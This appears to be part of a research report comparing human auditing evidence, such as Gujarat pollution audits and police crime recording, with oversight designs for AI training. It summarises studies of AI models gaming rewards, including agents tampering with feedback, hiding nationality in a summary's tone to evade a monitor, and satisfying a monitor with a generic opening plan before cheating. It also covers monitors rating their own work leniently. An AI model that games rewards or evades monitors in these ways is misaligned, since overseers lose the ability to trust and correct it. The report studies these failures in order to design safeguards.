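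The experts AISI interviewed disagree about whether monitoring an AI's actions would be enough to prevent harm, even with safeguards that block or reverse suspicious ones. AISI also warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

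## Evidence from human auditors, inspectors and police records

The models in these experiments responded only to training. Human auditors and supervisors also have clients, careers and colleagues, and they have had much longer to adapt to their incentives. Researchers and inspectors have compared some auditors' and supervisors' reports with independent evidence, most carefully in a field experiment with factories in India.

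### Factories that chose and paid their auditors

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, India, began requiring yearly environmental audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited each factory three times a year, measured pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

Factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit cost about 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind. Auditors therefore often cannot have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality. The rules nevertheless looked strict, because an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

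Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. The study covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
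- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

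Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old arrangement. The auditors did not know about these checks, and the regulator never received the results. The researchers could therefore measure false reporting in both groups.

### False reports and pollution

Under the old arrangement, about 56% of the colleges' readings were within the legal limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors'. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. For airborne particles, 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded the limit, but only 7% of the auditors' did.

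Factories knew when the auditor would come, so they could have run their pollution controls harder that day. This might explain part of the difference, but not why so many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure a clean factory properly. If so, some auditors were skipping proper measurements, as well as hiding pollution they knew about.

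| | Old arrangement | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' excess of readings within the limit, compared with the colleges' | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Auditors' excess of readings just below the limit | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Auditors' particle readings that were just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The reform removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance.

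In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same firm and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reform. Replacing worse auditors with better ones therefore does not fully explain the change in reporting. The comparison is close to a direct test for incentive leakage, since the same auditors reported differently on similar factories when their incentives changed.

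About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reform group than at those in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

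The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear penalties. Factories that exceeded a limit by less than half faced a closure notice or the loss of their electricity or water in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for factories at more than ten times the limit. More accurate reports therefore improved conduct mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

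### What the experiment cannot separate

Every factory in the reform group received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe if there were no repeat readings. Repeat readings would be a weak deterrent without random assignment, because auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win clients.

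Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Reported pollution in the reform group fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began, with no such jump in the comparison group. But the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of the second year, so the new pay may not be the only reason for the jump.

The sums involved suggest that neither the higher fee nor the accuracy pay would have been enough alone. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than skipping them. The new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one, and an auditor could collect it without measuring. Accuracy pay put at most 17,500 rupees at stake, which was also less than the saving from not measuring, though it could persuade an auditor who had already taken the measurements to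 report them truthfully. The risk of losing future work probably provided the remaining incentive to measure.

The pay formula also let an auditor offset an understated reading for one pollutant with an overstated reading for another, because it averaged the signed differences between the two sets of readings.

The colleges' readings play a similar role to the planted faults in Rahman's contract. Pollution varies between days and between factories, so an auditor who has not measured it cannot reliably guess what a second reading will show. The method depends on the honesty of the people who take the second reading, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period these people might start to collude with the auditors.

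### Police forces judged on their own crime figures

Gujarat's auditors worked for the factories they checked. In police forces, supervisors can be judged on figures their subordinates record, which is the first route of distortion described at the start.

When someone reports a crime in England and Wales, police staff decide whether to record it. National rules require them to record it if the reported events probably amount to a crime and no credible evidence contradicts this. Supervisors oversee these decisions, and an official called the force crime registrar audits them. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, collects the figures, and the Office for National Statistics publishes them. A force with a target for reducing burglary can meet it by preventing burglaries or by recording fewer of them.

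A household survey provides an independent check on police records because it asks people what crimes they have experienced and whether they told the police. According to the Police Foundation's *The shifting sands of recorded crime* (2015), the police recorded just over 90% of the crimes that people said they had reported in 2003/04, but only about 70% in 2012/13. If the number of reported crimes had stayed the same, this change alone would have reduced recorded crime by more than a fifth.

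Crime did fall, however. The Home Office (2014) pointed out in *The Government Response to the Thirteenth Report* that the survey itself and hospital admissions for assault both showed a fall. Police figures could therefore exaggerate a real improvement.

UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014) summarises a parliamentary committee's inquiry, published in April 2014 and prompted by a police whistleblower, James Patrick. The committee found strong evidence of under-recording, particularly of sexual offences, and said that numerical targets encouraged officers to misrecord crimes. The committee's chair told the House of Commons that targets were the main cause (Parallel Parliament, *Public Administration Select Committee*, 2014). During the inquiry, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" quality label from the crime figures.

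Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC) then examined all 43 forces. HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014) estimated that the police failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The unrecorded share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and judged 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 involving rape.

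### Targets, carelessness and missing reasons

HMIC put less weight on targets than the committee did. Its inspectors analysed 1,159 cases in which staff had logged an incident but wrongly recorded no crime. They attributed about half to inadequate supervision, 21% to ignorance of the rules, and more than a quarter to victims or officers giving up or officers disbelieving the victim. In 34 forces, frontline staff had received no basic training in crime recording. Many of these failures would probably have occurred without any targets, so one cannot treat the whole 19% as incentive leakage.

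Police correctly classified 96% of the crimes they recorded. This is evidence against widespread relabelling of serious crimes as minor ones, although inspectors found examples. In one, an officer changed a robbery to an assault after deciding that the victim's stolen shoes had probably fallen off.

HMIC wrote to 20 people who had told the committee about improper pressure, but none provided firm evidence. The inspectors did find evidence of it in the forces. One assistant chief constable had emailed all staff to say that the numbers of burglaries, robberies and similar crimes were too high, and told them to investigate reports before recording them. In another force, managers competed over crime figures linked to reduction targets. About a fifth of the staff who answered an online survey said they had felt pressure not to record a crime in the previous six months. People with a complaint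 may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

The inspectors could rarely establish why an individual crime was missing. In 19% of the errors, the file contained no reason. Such a file can be approved by a careless supervisor or by one who wants low figures. Similarly, in Tirole's model, a supervisor who hides proof looks the same as one who found nothing.

HMIC found that, after national targets were abolished, recording accuracy continued to decline until shortly before its inspection. Force crime registrars told inspectors that some middle managers still set their own targets, usually to limit the number of recorded crimes. A principal that removes a harmful reward at the top may therefore leave similar rewards in place further down.

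### What repeated inspection changed

The inspectorate, now called HMICFRS because it also covers fire services, continued to check the forces. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, published in August 2025, gives these estimates of the share of reported crimes that the police recorded:

| Inspection period | All crime | Violent crime | Sexual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
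| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

HMICFRS estimates that about 285,000 crimes a year still go unrecorded. The last row is not fully comparable with the others because the recording rules changed in May 2023. When a victim reports stalking or harassment together with another crime by the same person, the police now generally need to make only one record instead of two, so they have fewer chances to miss one.

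The Office for Statistics Regulation (2024), in *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, credits the inspections with an important part in the improvement, and all nine forces it interviewed agreed. Forces also trained their staff, and many moved recording decisions to specialist units. With no uninspected forces for comparison, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the inspections.

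The inspectors had an advantage over the other checking bodies because they could check evidence beyond the written records. They chose reports at random and listened to the original telephone calls. A recorded call does not depend on what the officer wrote later and, like the lasting evidence in Strulovici's paper, it can be checked repeatedly.

Most of the hierarchy did not examine the underlying crime records. The Home Office received about 900,000 records every quarter and looked for unusual trends, but declined to check individual records. The Office for National Statistics was one step further from the records. Before 2014, the figures carried an official quality label even though the body that awarded it had not verified the records behind them. Several layers of checking had therefore relied on the same police reports. The force crime registrars had access to the evidence, but HMIC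 found that some had little influence and that senior officers sometimes overruled them. Most forces failed to act on problems that their own audits had revealed.

The inspections created a new incentive to record too much. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, some forces took the attitude "better record a crime in case HMICFRS fails us". HMICFRS found that 379 of 16,257 recorded crimes, or 2.3%, should not have been recorded, and in some forces the share was as high as 5%. Some were honest mistakes, such as duplicates. If the national share applied to all 5.3 million crimes recorded in the year to March 2025, about 122,000 of those records would be unnecessary. This distortion is much smaller than the fall of more than 500,000 in unrecorded crimes.

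Crime recording was also much worse in a separate check, outside the main sample, of incidents that forces had closed as antisocial behaviour towards a particular person. The police had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes in these incidents. HMICFRS found that some forces misunderstood when to use this category, so the errors may be honest. But a force that wanted a good inspection result would have more reason to correct errors in the main sample than in areas that inspectors check less often.

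### Accounting firms and credit rating agencies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added a layer of oversight to US financial auditing, but companies continued to hire and pay the firms that audited them. Under the Act, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates those firms and sets fines. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but the Act did not require this.

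This is closer to adding Gujarat's repeat readings than to adopting its whole reform. By Duflo and colleagues' reasoning, the benefit would be limited, since an auditor can still gain clients by being lenient. The police evidence is more encouraging, because recording improved under inspection even though the staff who recorded crimes still worked for the forces judged on the figures. But police inspectors could check a crime record against the original telephone call. Valuing a company's assets often requires judgement, so an inspector may find it harder to prove that an auditor was too generous.

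Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Many are paid by the companies or institutions whose debt they rate, and two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that this affects the ratings. Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans or other debts. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these investments more accurately than the business-oriented team whose ratings went to investors, and the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

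Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Differences in the agencies' methods could explain a constant gap, but it is harder for them to explain one that grows with the fees at stake.

Reforms to the rating industry mostly left issuers paying for their own ratings. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which agencies would be paid upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee if it dislikes the rating, but the issuer can still take its next debt to another agency. Later legislation restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated.

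### Lessons for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" that follows the US model, so AI auditors would still earn fees from the developers they audit. The paper also suggests second audits, which correspond to the repeat readings in Gujarat. Coming closer to the full Gujarat reform would require developers to pay into a common fund and someone other than the developer to choose the auditor.

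Randomly assigning auditors to AI developers would be harder than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year and the work was fairly standard. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and an auditor may need months to understand one company's systems. Duflo and colleagues see a similar problem in financial auditing and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Longer assignments save effort but give the auditor and the developer more time to form a relationship.

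Changing who pays auditors would also not determine what they can see. Police forces gave the inspectors all their records of crime-related incidents from the previous three months, and the inspectors chose which to examine. An AI developer that can decide which models, logs and staff an auditor sees can influence the findings without paying the auditor. It can also offer a government tester access or refuse it, even though the tester does not need its fees.

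### How far the human evidence applies to AI models

The Gujarat reform has a fairly direct counterpart in training. An auditor whose client pays for a favourable report resembles a monitor whose reward rises when the agent's work passes, and paying auditors from a central fund corresponds to removing that link. Police over-recording has a counterpart in the critic that objected to almost everything in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Both the police and the critic had more to lose from missing a fault than from raising a false alarm.

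Other human evidence depends on people anticipating consequences. Gujarat's auditors reported higher pollution from the first season of the reform, before the researchers had specified any penalty for inaccuracy. The auditors could work out that they might lose future business if they filed false reports. Reinforcement learning usually changes a model only after it has received the rewards, so announcing a check may have little effect on its own. The reward-seeking models that Højmark and colleagues studied are an exception, because their behaviour changed with their beliefs about their grader. Such models might respond to an announced check much as people do, and might also be less careful when they believe that nobody is checking.

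People can also resist their incentives. James Patrick spoke out about his force's crime figures despite the risk to his career, and his complaint led to a national inquiry. Hurwicz's intervenors are people of this kind. A large police force is likely to include a few of them, since its members differ in character and experience. Copies of one AI model, however, share the same weights and training, so if one stays silent about a problem, the others will probably do the same in similar circumstances. Likewise, a model trained to report problems reliably would do so in every copy.

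Repeat checks are weaker when the checker shares the auditor's weights. The colleges in Gujarat took their own measurements with their own staff, so their mistakes were largely separate from the auditors'. Suppose an AI auditor misses 10% of faults, and a second model rechecks a random sample of the work it passed. If the second model also misses 10%, but for unrelated reasons, it will find about 90% of the missed faults in the sample. If it is a copy with the same blind spots, it will find almost none, and the principal will wrongly conclude that the first auditor made hardly any mistakes. Models from different developers may also share some blind spots if they were trained on much of the same data.

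## Safeguards compared across the three designs

Several safeguards change a layer's rewards: reward menus, planted faults, adaptive rewards, central payment of auditors, and rewards that never depend on reports from below. Others change who checks the work, when they check it, or which feedback counts in training. Random repeat checks, like those in Gujarat, are the most widely applicable of this second group.

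### Hidden random review

Agarwal and colleagues describe a version for AI training but did not test it. The solver submits an answer, and the auditor flags it or lets it pass. An outside judge, such as a person or a debate between models, then reviews every flagged answer and a random share ρ of the rest. The system draws the random sample only after the answer and the auditor's decision are final, and it hides the draw from both models. Otherwise the auditor could check only the answers due for review.

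| | Judge finds the answer wrong | Judge finds the answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor flagged it | Successful catch | Unsuccessful flag |
| Auditor passed it | Exposed miss | Confirmed pass |

Both models can lose reward when a missed error is exposed, so the auditor can no longer avoid all penalties by staying silent. This addresses the problem of a monitor that stops checking and makes collusion riskier. An answer that nobody has reviewed gets no verdict, and the developer should not record it as correct.

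Suppose an auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers and passes 900. The judge reviews all 100 flagged answers and finds 80 wrong. With ρ at 5%, it also reviews 45 of the passed answers and finds 3 wrong. Each of those 45 represents 1/ρ, or 20, passed answers, so the principal estimates that the auditor missed 3 × 20 = 60 wrong answers. The estimated total is 80 + 60 = 140, or 14% of all answers. Without the reweighting, the principal would see 83 wrong answers among the 145 reviewed and might conclude that 57% of the solver's work was wrong.

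The estimate is right on average, but a single one can be far off. If the true number of misses is M, its standard deviation is

√(M × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

With 60 true misses among the 900 answers, this gives:

| Share reviewed (ρ) | Average number of reviews | Average number of misses found | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance of finding no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 0.6 | 77 | 55% |
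| 5% | 45 | 3 | 34 | 5% |
| 20% | 180 | 12 | 15 | Almost zero |

At 1%, the principal will more often than not find no misses, and a single miss produces an estimate of 100. A small ρ also weakens deterrence. If the auditor never flags anything and ρ is 5%, even a perfect judge exposes only one wrong answer in 20. A solver that gains 0.3 from each wrong answer then needs a penalty above 6 to deter it. Penalties this large and rare make the training signal erratic.

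More reviews reduce the random error but don't correct for a biased judge. Suppose the judge recognises all 60 misses but also marks 10% of the right answers as wrong. On average it will mark about 7 of the 45 answers it reviews as wrong, and the estimate rises to 144. A judge with much the same blind spots as the auditor might recognise only a third of the misses, which gives an estimate of 20. The judge's verdicts also set the auditor's reward, so training teaches the auditor to flag whatever the judge tends to mark as wrong and pass whatever it overlooks, which is the kind of leakage the review should prevent.

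A judge that is better than chance may not deter the solver from giving wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues show that deterrence requires wrong answers to lose reward more often than right ones, which depends on the auditor as well as the judge. Suppose the auditor flags 20% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, and the judge condemns 40% of the wrong answers it sees and 30% of the right ones. If 5% of unflagged answers also go to the judge (ρ = 5%), it sees 24% of wrong answers and 43% of right ones. Wrong answers then lose reward 9.6% of the time and right ones 12.9%, so a larger penalty would favor wrong answers even more.

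Most of the evidence for random review comes from studies of people. In Gujarat, random review was one part of a successful package of measures. Police recording improved under repeated inspection, but there was no comparison group. Random review suits audit hierarchies and monitors of monitors, where a judge can often repeat the check. In recursive reward modelling, the obvious judge is the user working without the helper, and that user may be unable to assess the work at all.

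### Feedback that an action cannot influence

Random review also assumes that the agent cannot interfere with the judge's verdict. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can alter their own feedback. In its method, the agent picks two actions at each step, independently of each other. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

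Suppose an agent can either work, which its supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering also adds 10 to whatever rating the system records next. In ordinary training, tampering is recorded as 10 and working as 1. With decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time adds an average of 5 to the recorded rating of each action. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, so training favours work.

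In the experiment, the agent collected apples in a simulated 3D world. The system stored each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded rating differed from the true one by more than 10 at any point.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
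| Ordinary rewards with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval itself. The supervisor rated each action separately, so the agent had no reason to set up future tampering. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment did not test a supervisor who makes mistakes.

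The proof for decoupled approval assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. This might roughly describe an agent that can corrupt a monitor's log, but it does not describe persuasion. A misleading criticism improves the judge's opinion of that criticism in particular, and asking the judge about another criticism from the same critic would reward the same trick. Decoupled approval therefore offers little protection against judge hacking.

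### Approving steps before their results are known

An agent can also use one step to weaken the check on a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that follow:

credit for step i = r(i) + γ × r(i+1) + γ² × r(i+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ sets how much later rewards count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose crediting a step only with its own immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The approval reflects how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. They call this myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, since the training is short-sighted but the overseer looks ahead.

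In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for the share of them that its program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which a poor program could pass. MONA used the same two rewards but did not reward the test-writing step for the program's later success. The model trained this way earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

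In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model avoided the penalty but conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary, for instance describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on the decision.

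The loan experiment is weaker evidence about monitors than it first appears. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information in the tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so pressure from the monitor may have contributed little to the hiding.

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions that a frozen model made from each summary, the hidden signals returned. The summary writer had learned to steer the frozen model. The same could happen in layered oversight if an overseer approved a report because a higher layer later accepted the result. To prevent this, the overseer has to judge whether the step looks sensible without seeing how it turned out.

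*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines a simpler MONA environment in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees the first box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In data released by the original MONA researchers, agents cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA.

Heath then replaced the ideal approval with learned classifiers, which are closer to what a developer would have. The best of these runs showed no cheating, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent also had little chance to learn to cheat. It is therefore still unclear whether MONA works with imperfect approval.

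MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a program that recognised the tests and returned the expected outputs. An agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. Because the agent learns only strategies that look good to the overseer, it may miss better ones that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended more monitoring first.

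### Keeping one monitor out of training

Monitoring is most useful when the agent has not learned to evade it. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, the tampering detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had never trained against it. When the detector's output became a penalty, a new agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Baker and colleagues' coding agent likewise learned to keep its cheating out of its written reasoning.

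Developers can avoid this by keeping at least one monitor out of the reward and using it only to accept or reject finished models. Suppose 20 of 100 training runs produce honest models, and the held-out monitor passes 95% of honest models and 25% of cheating ones. It passes 19 honest models and 20 cheating ones, so almost half of the accepted models are honest. If developers had trained every model to satisfy the monitor and the cheating ones had learned to pass, only 20% of the accepted models would be honest. However, each rejected run wastes computing power, and developers who keep adjusting their training until the monitor passes a model start to train against it.

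A recent experiment suggests that how a monitor enters training also matters. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor that reads a model's internal activity. They prepared it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that almost never cheated at the coding tasks, using examples of cheating and honest work written by another model. They then froze the monitor and applied it to a later version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to cheat. Among 553 responses, the monitor flagged every cheating response and raised 14 false alarms. An AI judge found passages it linked to cheating in ten of those 14 responses.

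They also used the frozen monitor to guide new training in two ways. In the first, they lowered the model's reward when the monitor flagged its text. Cheating stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, and the monitor still detected nearly all of a set of known cheating responses. In the second, they added the monitor's score directly to the training loss. By the end, the monitor no longer flagged the known cheating responses. This is likely because the direct penalty provides exact information about how to alter the internal activity that the monitor reads, whereas a reward only makes some outputs more common than others.

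This result is more encouraging than Baker and colleagues', but it covers one model, one kind of task and 720 steps. The starting model rarely cheated, so there were few undetected tricks for training to reinforce. The check on the monitor used old cheating responses, so it provides little evidence about how well the monitor detects new forms of cheating.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports a less favourable case, in which the score from one monitor of internal activity fell as low as it could go while models cheated in every run. When a monitor scored only the beginning of their text, models satisfied it by opening with a generic plan before they cheated. The study concludes that any monitor used in training needs a separate check on behaviour.

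A held-out monitor can still become less accurate because, as Anwar and colleagues found, training changes the agent's reasoning even when the agent isn't rewarded for satisfying a monitor. Developers therefore need to test the monitor occasionally against ground truth.

### Separating duties and rotating overseers

An overseer rewarded for a low flag rate can earn that reward by raising the monitor's threshold. The direct remedy is to let someone with no stake in the number of flags set the threshold.

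Hidden random review strengthens this separation. In the earlier example, raising the threshold cut flagged faults from 80 to 30 and increased misses from 20 to 70, so the total of confirmed faults and estimated misses would have stayed around 100. A principal who judged the overseer on this total would give it no reason to move the threshold. But at a 5% review rate, the estimate of misses is too noisy to show the change reliably in one batch of 1,000, so the principal would have to combine several batches.

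The move to specialist recording units may have helped the police, but inspections and training over the same period could also explain the improvement. A separate official offers little protection if the people judged on the figures can overrule that official, as senior officers sometimes overruled force crime registrars.

*DeepInnovator* (2026) trains a research agent with one model that suggests improvements and another that sets the reward by judging whether the revised work is better. The agent gains nothing by imitating the phrasing of the suggestions, because the model that writes them has no part in the reward. But the paper's claim that this "effectively blocks common reward hacking pathways" is too strong, since the agent can still exploit mistakes by the model that sets the reward.

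Rotation is meant to keep an overseer from becoming too close to those it oversees. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes agencies that rotate staff so that regulators do not gradually adopt the views of the industry they regulate, but it does not measure how well this works. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same factory did little good under the old arrangement, because the next auditor also needed the factory's business.

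Replacing an AI monitor with a copy of itself changes only its memory of earlier cases. Rotating monitors during training is more clearly useful if they have different weaknesses. Suppose honest solutions earn a reward half the time and a trick always fools one monitor. If that monitor checks every case, the trick earns more than honest work. If developers randomly choose one of three monitors for each case and the other two catch the trick, it earns a reward only a third of the time, and training favours honesty. On harder tasks, where honest solutions earn a reward less than a third of the time, training would still favour the trick.

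Rotation requires each new auditor to learn a developer's systems, and it also requires a clear rule about what counts as a different model. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer could slightly modify a sanctioned model and present it as a new one. The same approach could keep a monitor in place when it is due for replacement.

### Using different models at different layers

Rotation, random review and cross-checks all work better when the models involved make different mistakes. That may be getting harder to arrange. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models get more capable.

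If an auditor and a judge each miss a share m of faults, and their misses have a correlation of c, the judge also overlooks a share

m + c × (1 − m)

of the faults that the auditor missed. Suppose that both models miss 10% of faults, that the auditor has therefore missed 60 of 600 wrong answers, and that the judge never condemns a right answer. Random review would then give these estimates:

| Correlation between their misses | Auditor's misses that the judge also overlooks | Average estimate of the 60 misses |
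|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 54 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 38 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 22 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

The principal can measure this correlation by giving both models the same 100 planted faults. If each misses 10 and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss about 1 fault. If they both miss 4, the correlation is about 0.33. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so this figure could be too low. The principal also needs to repeat the test when either model changes, and after training an agent on their verdicts, because training makes the faults that both overlook more common.

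These shared mistakes, like a model's leniency towards its own work, are honest errors until training rewards an agent for exploiting them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same code and computer actions, presented either in a new conversation as material from a user or as something the model had just produced. The models often rated the work as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own.

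When a model rated repairs to real software in a new conversation, it gave a working repair a higher rating than a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated its own repair in a follow-up message, and to 89% when it wrote the repair and the rating in one response. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for failing repairs. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code in which they had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action.

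Telling a model that it had written the work had little effect by itself. The bias came mainly from where the work appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had produced the work. A larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce it. Developers can easily miss the bias if they test a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other models, because the monitor may perform well on those and then rate its own work too leniently once deployed.

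This leniency resembles collusion in its effect, but no reward caused it, so it is not incentive leakage. Moving the work to a new conversation takes little effort and removes most of the bias, even if the same model does the checking. It does not help catch errors that two copies of the model share. To catch those, the principal needs a model with different weaknesses or a check that does not depend on a model's judgement, such as running the code.

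### The three designs side by side

In recursive reward modelling, the main danger is a helper that learns to persuade a user who cannot check its claims. The best-supported protection is to include tasks with known answers and reward the helper for getting them right. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions well with this kind of reward, and Shao and colleagues kept their verifier's scores tied to experts' scores. Both experiments used mathematics, and neither trained a long chain of helpers. MONA instead addresses cheating over several steps, and decoupled approval addresses tampering with feedback.

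When monitors are themselves monitored, the agent can learn to evade its monitor, and the monitor can learn to give judgments that the layer above favors. The latter happened in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, where the judge's scores rose without any improvement in the answers. Several training experiments support keeping one monitor out of the reward and comparing its judgments with ground truth. Hidden random review would also help catch a monitor that has stopped checking, but it has only been proposed for AI training, not tested.

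Audit hierarchies have the strongest evidence, which comes from a randomised experiment by Duflo and colleagues. The experiment supports their reform as a whole rather than any one part. Applying this evidence to AI developers still requires extrapolating from factories, where an auditor could measure pollution with standard equipment.

| Design | Who earns what | Likeliest distortion | Best-supported safeguard | Kind of evidence |
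|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | The agent earns the score of a reward model trained on assisted feedback. The helper earns the user's rating of its help. | The helper persuades the user instead of informing them | Reward the helper for being right on tasks with known answers | Training experiments in mathematics with a single critic or verifier |
| Monitor of monitors | The agent earns the monitor's score. The monitor earns a higher model's grade. | The agent evades the monitor, or the monitor adapts its reports to the higher model | Keep one monitor out of all rewards and test it against ground truth | Training experiments, mostly on coding tasks, with mixed results when a monitor does enter the reward |
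| Audit hierarchy | The auditor earns fees from the client. The oversight body depends on its funders and on those who appoint its board. | The auditor reports leniently to keep the client | Random repeat checks, combined with random assignment and central payment of auditors | A randomised field experiment with factories, and police records before and after inspections |
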